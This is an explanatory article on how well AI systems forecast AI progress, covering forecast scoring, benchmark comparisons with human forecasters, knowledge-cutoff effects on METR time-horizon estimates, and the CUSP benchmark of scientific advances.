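# AI systems forecasting the progress and risks of AI itself

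## What it means for an AI system to forecast AI

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers questions in text. When asked about the future, it can give a probability, a date or an amount, which researchers can later compare with what happened. Most work on these forecasts has dealt with elections, wars, interest rates and similar public events. A smaller part deals with how fast AI will advance, what harm it may do, and how much of AI research is already automated. Whether AI can forecast AI progress remains an open question, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on conversations with forecasting researchers.

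Questions about AI differ in when, and whether, anyone can check the answer. "What will the best score on SWE-bench Verified be at the end of this year?" is easy to check, because anyone can look up the score when the date comes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of 500 real software problems. "In what year will artificial general intelligence arrive?" is harder. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Expert estimates of its date lie decades apart, and people may well disagree afterwards about whether it has arrived. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes asking Autocast, an AI tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Nobody can confirm a No before 2100, and if the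 answer is Yes, most of the people who could have checked it will be dead.

### How a model produces a forecast

A model's first resource is its training text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn researchers against relying on them in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed the instructions to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The press had already discussed such a visit in October, so Paleka and colleagues allow that the model may have guessed. But whenever the training data already contains the outcome,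 a correct answer is not evidence of foresight.

Retrieval software gives the model search results or documents to read before it answers, so that it has information from after its training cutoff. Metaculus runs its own forecasting programs, or bots, on one fixed prompt that shows the procedure in a simple form. The software fills in the question, some background, the exact criteria for a Yes, a summary of recent news and today's date. The model must then write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and finally a probability between 0 and 100. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sound for most subjects but may not be for AI, and a model that follows it will probably lower its estimates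 of AI progress.

Commercial systems wrap these steps in a longer program, which developers call a scaffold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one such system, from the startup FutureSearch, was asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents to research parts of the problem separately. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring but weak evidence of accuracy, since all three could draw on the same published material.

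Forecasting each question several times seems to help too. Metaculus (2026) surveyed the makers of bots in its autumn 2025 tournament. Prize-winners reported that their bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest, and 86% of winners combined several forecasts into one.

### Scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome *o* is then 1 for yes or 0 for no. The usual measure of a stated probability *f* is the Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines as (*f* − *o*)². Researchers average the score over all the questions, and lower is better.

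Suppose a model gives 80% to a new benchmark record by June, 30% to a new AI law by then, and 60% to the release of a particular product. The record is broken, but the law isn't passed and the product isn't released. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the model's score is their average, about 0.163. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is worse. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%.

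A forecaster is well calibrated if its forecasts match, on average, what happens. When a well-calibrated model gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The same applies to amounts and dates, so when the model answers "two years", the wait should average two years. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that 30% of questions of a certain type resolve Yes, and answers 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the questions more likely to resolve Yes from the rest.

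Scores do little to separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. If there is no treaty, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and about 0.0005, which won't show which system had better judgement. The blogger, whose movement is campaigning for such a treaty, set both forecasts aside because he thought these systems weren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but there is no track record to test this against.

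### Errors by forecast and errors by outcome

How someone groups a set of forecasts can determine whether they find bias in it. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster might give a probability of 80% to each of 100 AI milestones and 20% to each of another 100.

| Stated probability | Milestones that happened | Milestones that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |

The rows of the table group the milestones by forecast. In both rows, the share of milestones that happened matches the forecast exactly, so the forecaster is calibrated. The columns group the milestones by outcome. Of the 100 milestones that happened, 80 had a forecast of 80% and 20 had a forecast of 20%. Their average forecast was 68%, which looks 32 points too low. The average for the milestones that did not happen was 32%, which looks 32 points too high. The forecaster has made no systematic mistake,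 because anyone who is less than certain will seem to have given too low a probability to what happened and too high a probability to what did not.

The same thing happens with date forecasts. Suppose a certain kind of milestone takes one, two or three years, equally often, and nobody can tell in advance which. The best single forecast is two years, which gives a signed date error (predicted date minus actual date, so positive when the prediction is too late) of +1 year for the quick milestones, −1 year for the slow ones and zero on average. An analyst who groups the errors by outcome could correctly report that the forecaster predicts quick milestones too late and slow ones too early, but this would not be evidence of poor forecasting.

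Analysts who collect milestones too early can also mistake a calibrated forecaster for one who predicts advances too late. If they stop after two years, the slowest third of milestones has not arrived and drops out of the sample, and the average error among the rest is +0.5 years. Studies of when AI advances arrive, including CUSP, have to account for this bias because they can only sample advances that have already arrived.

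### Models against people on general questions

Metaculus runs the FutureEval tournaments, in which bots and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The team of the best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the following season, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still ranked above every bot, and a team of all 274 bots, rather than only the best ones, scored −12.08.

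Models without a scaffold do worse. In May 2026, the best of the models Metaculus runs with a simple prompt trailed the Pros by about 16 points on Metaculus's scale. Their performance is closer to what someone gets by typing a question into a chatbot, so the tournament results overstate the accuracy an ordinary user can expect.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data series such as share prices and protest counts. In the first round, in 2024, Karger and colleagues found the superforecasters clearly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the institute had published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind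 were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions.

There are good reasons to discount this somewhat. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing their forecasts with current ones grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and has a stake in the matter, adds in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone, though they do better in teams. *Not So Fast* also presents evidence of copying. On market questions, the forecasts of one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found that 442 had scored worse than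 they would have by repeating the market price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, beat the price by more than luck could explain.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions a season. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over years. Even before the final result, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likened Cup placings to exhibition matches. Still, the Cup and both benchmarks suggest that the best AI systems are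 about level with very good human forecasters on general questions that resolve within months.

None of these results includes a separate score for questions about AI. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists "AI itself" among its subjects, and one typical question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. But Metaculus breaks the scores down by answer format, and the Forecasting Research Institute by source of question. Even a separate score would need careful interpretation, because a model can borrow human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it since May 2023 and had posted their reasoning online.

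### The human record on AI progress

An AI system that forecasts as accurately as people is less useful on subjects that people forecast badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, on AI and other dangers, that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

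In a newer case from that post, the median expert on the institute's panel expected in late 2025 that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The set was small (a reader noted beneath the post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems), but the best score for 2026 will now be at least 33%, more than double the forecast. Early results like this can only expose forecasts that are too low, sometimes within weeks, because a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline.

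A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, avoids that problem because all its questions ran to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the 421 respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
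| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low on Cybench, far too low on revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that scores rise quickly to the ceiling once a benchmark enters the steep part of its curve, but scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled below the ceiling. The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half even though they had unusually high expectations for AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

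The human record leans towards underestimating AI, with exceptions. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the grouping problem. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have been too slow every year, and cites a 5% chance, given in summer 2026, that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) within the year. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win the Cup, which a bot then won. Both examples are events that happened, and even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low when only such events are counted. The AI Digest questions are stronger evidence because the organisers fixed them in advance.

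Some researchers whom Astral Codex Ten consulted see no special problem. They argue that AI capabilities rise together, so the misses since 2022 may amount to one large error that affected many questions. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little, which may work less well for AI than trusting a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add data and computing power. If the second group is right, AI forecasters that copy the habits of good human forecasters will copy this weakness too. According to experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, telling a model to adopt the view of people who expect very fast progress does not fix the problem, because the model then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that view would imply for each.

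## What a model misses about AI after its training ends

A model with good judgement will still forecast AI badly if it starts from old facts, and facts about AI go out of date within months. The length of task that AI can complete changes especially fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems' abilities, pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

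METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. On a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the model's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them (it is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes). METR's tasks are also tidy and self-contained, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that AI can do any two-hour job.

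### An outdated level, an outdated rate and lost time

Suppose a model's training data ends in August 2025, and someone asks it on 5 February 2026 how long a task AI can complete. The newest figure in that data could be for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. METR (2026) puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes in a table from January 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of the question. METR (2026) puts that model at 719 minutes in a March post on its modelling choices, so an answer that repeats the GPT-5 figure is wrong by a factor of 3.4.

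A model could do better by extrapolating. If the time horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*D*) in *d* days. The two releases are 182 days apart. METR's January post gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024.

| Days the model thinks have passed | Doubling time it assumes | Its answer | Approximate error against 719 minutes |
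|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 214 minutes | 70% too low |
| 91 | 89 days | 435 minutes | 40% too low |
| 182 | 196 days | 407 minutes | 43% too low |
| 182 | 131 days | 561 minutes | 22% too low |
| 182 | 89 days | 883 minutes | 23% too high |

An answer of 214 minutes gives an outdated level, while 407 minutes allows for progress but at an outdated rate. METR's headline trend in August 2025 was still a doubling about every seven months, and the two faster figures came out only in January 2026. A model can also misjudge how much time has passed. If it uses the fastest rate but assumes that only three months have passed, its answer is about as far off as one based on the right date and the slowest rate.

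The example is hypothetical, and METR changed its method between the two figures. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. A real model with an August 2025 cutoff could only have seen the lower number, and would be off by a factor of 5.2 if it repeated that number. In March METR fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes this correction.

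The measurements are imprecise, too. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 719 minutes to 431 on the tasks METR has kept private. The slow extrapolation is close to 431 minutes, and the fastest is about double that. So we can't tell from this example which doubling time a model should have used.

The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. The step from 214 to 719 minutes is in the harder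 range, so it probably represents more progress than tripling did when GPT-4's horizon was three or four minutes.

The rate of AI progress can also change after a model's training ends. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A model whose training stopped in August 2025 could only have learned the slower pace, and knowing today's date would not correct that. METR urges caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also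 removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version of the report, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years, so when a developer collects training text, the most recent months are thinly covered, even if the text runs up to the stated cutoff. In August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was at most a few weeks old, while METR's figure of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been online since April. The older figure would probably appear more often in training text that included both. If a model trained on that text gave the older figure as the current record, it would be wrong by a factor of about 13.

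A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it really knows a subject. Old pages that reappear in new collections of web text can make this date earlier. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) suggest in *Are LLMs Prescient?* that recent years may also be under-represented in training data because many websites began to block data collection after ChatGPT appeared.

Developers also train models in stages, for example on a huge body of general text, then on a smaller batch of newer text, and then on examples of good answers. If these stages use text from different periods, a model will know less about later events, and its knowledge will drop in steps. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in *LLMLagBench*. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked the drafts by hand, and kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers nobody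 could have reliably known in advance. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure searched the scores for sudden drops.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Drops in score | Average score before the first drop | Questions refused after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
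| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

The reliable knowledge of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mostly ends almost a year before its stated cutoff. This is worse for users because the model still answered most questions about later events instead of refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 had some knowledge of 2023 and 2024, but its average score for that period was 0.93 and it refused nearly half the questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained it on general text up to early 2023 and then added selected newer material.

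That explanation may be wrong. In the same results, models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot also show a first drop in the second half of February 2023, all within about a week of Claude Sonnet 4's. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same time. A change in the web text they all use, or a run of harder questions, would better explain the shared timing. The final drops are firmer evidence because they fall on different dates for different models, mostly close to the dates the developers state. Refusals also complicate the results because a developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training data included some information about them.

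*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' knowledge is biased towards the past. Newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini predicted events better than their predecessors but lost accuracy faster after release. The comparison is rough because it treats a model's release date as its training cutoff, even though training usually ends months earlier.

Models often misstate their own cutoffs, so even a model given today's date can misjudge how old its information is. When Pęzik and colleagues asked, Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, about two years before its scores dropped. Such errors can make forecasts too high as well as too low. If Grok 4 extrapolated from a late-2024 time horizon as if it dated from November 2023, it would add a year of progress that the figure already includes. With a doubling time of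 196 days, its answer would be about 3.6 times too high.

### How accuracy falls as training data ages

Dai and colleagues built Daily Oracle, a benchmark that uses software to write questions from each day's news. They asked models 16,783 true-or-false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events between January 2020 and December 2024, without giving them any documents. Average accuracy fell between the start and end of the period from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

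Accuracy often fell faster after the training cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before its April 2023 cutoff and by 18.5% per year afterward, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which exaggerates some of the other declines. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B finished at 36% on true-or-false questions, well below chance.

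Some of the decline may have a cause other than worsening judgement, since a model may remember what happened before its cutoff but has to forecast what happened afterwards. The questions cover general news, so the drop may be larger or smaller for questions about AI.

Li, Wang and colleagues separated memory from judgement more cleanly in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). They gave the same forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, and to GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. They told both models to use only knowledge from before 2023, but DeepSeek still had a Brier score of 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen resolved, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. DeepSeek's advantage had come from knowing the period, not from forecasting better. CUSP is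 also meant to separate the two for advances in AI.

### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

Retrieval can immediately correct a model's outdated figure if the search finds the current one. Dai and colleagues tested a basic form of retrieval by giving models up to five news articles per question, all published before the event. Accuracy generally improved as they allowed newer articles. Mixtral 8x7B also refused fewer questions, 3–15% instead of 14–28%. But Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none.

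Accuracy still declined over time, no matter how recent the articles were. Dai and colleagues then gave the models the article each question came from, so that they only had to find the answer in the text. Scores rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later events. Dai and colleagues think the models' knowledge of the world had become outdated, which made new text harder for them to interpret. If so, the problem could be serious for AI news, because an article from 2026 mentions many models and benchmarks that did not exist in 2025. The models in this experiment are old and some are very small, so current ones may interpret unfamiliar news better.

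News can also mislead a model that reads it correctly. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from prediction markets, first with only the question and its date, then with up to ten news snippets added. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions but fell from 68% to 58% on technology questions. Each category had only 25 questions, so one changed answer moves a model's score by four points, and GPT-5's accuracy on technology did not change. This evidence is weak, but it is a reason to check whether news helps on AI questions.

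Karkar and Chopra's examples of how the snippets misled models are more informative than the averages. One model correctly judged that US tariffs on China were unlikely to pass 150% by the end of June 2025, then reversed its forecast after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. Another question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Most of the search results were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered as if the question were about the show.

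Both mistakes are easy to make with AI news. Companies announce models before they release them, and the same measure can have several values. A search for GPT-5's time horizon in February 2026 could return 138 minutes or 214 minutes, each correct for the version of METR's test that produced it. A model that found 138 on one page and 214 on another could report rapid progress when METR had only changed its tasks.

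### Briefing a model before asking about AI

Anyone who asks a model about AI can guard against the three errors with a short briefing:

1. Give today's date and the date of the newest information the model should rely on.
2. Give the current records on the measures that matter, each with its date and the version of the test.
3. Give recent rates of change and the period that each rate covers.
4. Ask the model to state the starting figure, the rate and the elapsed time behind its answer, so that a reader can check the arithmetic.

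This procedure is based on the errors described above, but no trial has yet shown how much it improves forecasts about AI. Its third step needs the most care because the forecast depends largely on the rate chosen. In the time-horizon example, METR's three doubling times give results from 407 to 883 minutes for the same starting figure. Giving the model all three and requiring it to give reasons for its choice is safer than giving it one and treating the result as the model's own forecast.

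Even a careful briefing lags behind the technology. A briefing written on 5 February 2026 could not have included METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR published on 20 February. The highest figure in METR's January table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Repeating that figure would have been wrong by a factor of 2.2, which is better than 3.4. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every model, so its latest record may not belong to the most capable model available.

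Measures can also stop working at the top of their range. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model that doesn't know about the warning and extrapolates past that point will produce a number that nobody can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A model briefed only on time horizons would miss this weakness, and its forecasts for research that depends on judgement would probably be too high.

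## Predicting when AI advances will arrive: the CUSP study

Questions about advances made after a model's knowledge cutoff can test its foresight instead of its memory. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build CUSP (Cutoff-conditioned Unseen Scientific Progress), a benchmark described in *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*. They released it in May 2026 and revised the study in July. The benchmark covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI, and they tested six models on it.

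### From papers to questions

The events in the natural sciences come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. For AI, Wu and colleagues took papers from weekly top-ten lists and from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and research, and added 59 records from benchmark leaderboards. They ranked the Hugging Face papers by readers' votes and citations, so most AI results got into CUSP only after they had succeeded and then attracted attention.

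GPT-4o wrote the questions from the papers' abstracts, leaving out new names that would give the answer away. It wrote four types:

- Yes/no: will a method reach a certain result by a certain month? The correct answer is "yes" for the result and month in the paper, and "no" for an altered version with a harder target.
- Multiple choice: which of four technical approaches will reach the result?
- Open-ended: what method could solve this problem?
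- Date: in which month will the result arrive?

One date question was when an AI system would score 21.6% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The answer was June 2025. Grok-3, a model from xAI, compared each question with its paper's abstract and rejected those that were vague or misstated the paper, leaving 17,429 of the original 23,771.

### Results after each model's cutoff

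For dates, a model's score depends on *d*, the number of months between its answer and the true month:

score = *e*^(−0.1*d*)

A prediction scores 1 if it names the exact month, 0.30 if it is a year early or late, and 0.09 if it is two years early or late. The table gives each model's results on events after its own cutoff.

| Model | Training cutoff | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
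| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 0.178 |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 0.500 |

GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On yes/no questions it scored 49.1%, no better than a coin toss. CUSP contains more altered questions (3,656) than original ones (2,755), so someone who always answered "no" would score 57.0% on the whole set, higher than any of the six models did.

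The models' yes/no answers depended more on the model than on the question. These figures cover all events, before and after the cutoffs.

| Model | Said "yes" to results that happened | Said "yes" to altered, harder targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% |
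| gpt-oss-20b | 17.6% | 22.4% |

Llama answered yes to nearly every question, and gpt-oss-20b answered no to most. Four of the six models answered yes slightly more often for the harder targets. The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.4 averaged 70% confidence in its yes/no answers but was right half the time.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the yes/no questions are the weakest part of CUSP. The altered version of a question sometimes sets a target only slightly harder than the original. One question was about a thin film that blocks 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and the altered version raised the figure to 75. A forecaster would need remarkable foresight to answer "yes" at 70 and "no" at 75.

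The "no" answers are also uncertain. Grok-3 checked only that the abstract did not support the altered claim, not that the claim was false. In one case, GPT-4o added a condition about particles smaller than 2 nanometres to a finding about catalysts. The abstract does not mention that size, so "no" became the official answer, though the finding may well hold for such particles.

Even when GPT-5.4 could search the web freely, it scored only 55% on yes/no questions about events after its cutoff. Some of the errors were the model's own. For example, one question set a target of 90% on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, by June 2025. GPT-5.4 found scores of about 85% and incorrectly answered "yes" because progress was fast. But since GPT-5.4 barely beat chance when it could look up the outcomes, a similar score without search is poor evidence about its ability to forecast.

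The multiple-choice results are more convincing, but GPT-4o made up the three wrong approaches, while the right one came from a real paper. A capable model might recognise the real one by its wording, or by how well it fits the result in the question. Giving models the four options without the question would show how much the wording helps.

On the open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 scored 5.04 out of 10 and the next best model scored 4.18. GPT-5.4's proposals were detailed (6.21 for specificity) but mostly differed from what the researchers had done (3.30 for alignment with the paper). A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. On 60 answers that people also graded, its scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs, so small differences between models on this task mean little.

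### Is AI easier to predict than other sciences?

The models' date score was better for AI than for any other named field, averaging 0.481 on events after their cutoffs. A model would get that score if it were wrong by about seven months every time. AI was one of the harder fields on multiple-choice questions, where the models scored 53.4%.

Multiple-choice accuracy varied widely between models. Over all events, GPT-5.4 got 81.7% of the AI questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 76.5%, while gpt-oss-20b got 36.6% and Llama 33.2%. GPT-5.4 had an advantage because about 70% of its questions concerned events from before its cutoff. But across all fields, its accuracy was only about four percentage points higher on those events than on later ones, so memory probably explains little of its lead. Recent models seem fairly good at recognising which approach to an AI problem will work.

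Wu and colleagues conclude from the date scores that the timing of progress is more predictable in AI than in biology, chemistry or physics. A simpler explanation is that models give earlier dates for AI. Every event in CUSP had happened by March 2026, so a model that predicts fast progress in AI and slow progress in chemistry will score better on AI, even if it can't predict which AI advances will come first.

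Llama's results support this explanation. Its answers cluster around the middle of 2025 in every field, and its date score is only a little higher for AI (0.554) than for biology (0.502). GPT-4o tends to give much later dates, and the gap between its scores is wider, with 0.421 for AI and 0.135 for biology. If the timing of AI advances were inherently easier to predict, Llama's AI score should also have been well above its biology score.

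Llama's results also show that a good date score doesn't require knowledge of particular advances. Llama has the best date score of the six models but the worst multiple-choice score. Answering "July 2025" to every question would score about 0.52 if the events were spread evenly over the 27 months, slightly more than Llama's 0.500, although a forecaster couldn't have known in advance that July 2025 was a good answer.

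The models did no better on yes/no questions about AI than on those about other fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 60.2%, but always answering "no" would have been right about 64% of the time.

### What search could and could not add

A model might forecast badly because it lacks information or because it uses information badly. To find out which, Wu and colleagues tested four models on 500 randomly chosen events in three ways: without search, with search limited to pages from before the model's cutoff, and with unrestricted search, which let the model look up the outcome. GPT-5.4 had these scores on the 123 events after its cutoff.

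| Task | No search | Earlier pages only | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Yes/no | 53% | 49% | 55% |

On dates, searching the earlier literature narrowed the gap by 0.07, leaving 0.44. The search tool itself worked well, raising the date score from 0.28 to 0.72 on events from before GPT-5.4's cutoff, where the restricted search could find the paper in question.

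Wu and colleagues go too far when they take the remaining 0.44, which they call the "forecasting gap", as a sign that models cannot turn knowledge into forecasts. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 was looking up publication dates, so even the best possible forecaster would score lower, and CUSP does not estimate by how much.

The size of the gap also depends on how well a model searches, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar date score after its cutoff (0.27), and earlier pages raised it by less than 0.01. Its forecasting gap was only 0.12 because it often failed to find the right date even with unrestricted search, reaching just 0.39.

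In the May version, Wu and colleagues also reported that the gap widens for highly cited papers, which would mean that models are worst at predicting the most important advances. For GPT-5.4's open-ended answers, the gap rose from 0.06 points out of 10 on the least cited quarter of papers to 0.875 on the most cited quarter, but only two papers in the most cited quarter came after the model's cutoff. DeepSeek R1 had 51 such papers, and its gap was smaller on the most cited quarter (0.19) than on the least cited (0.44).

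Papers from before the cutoff did little to help GPT-5.4 predict when later advances would arrive, and they did not help it choose between approaches.

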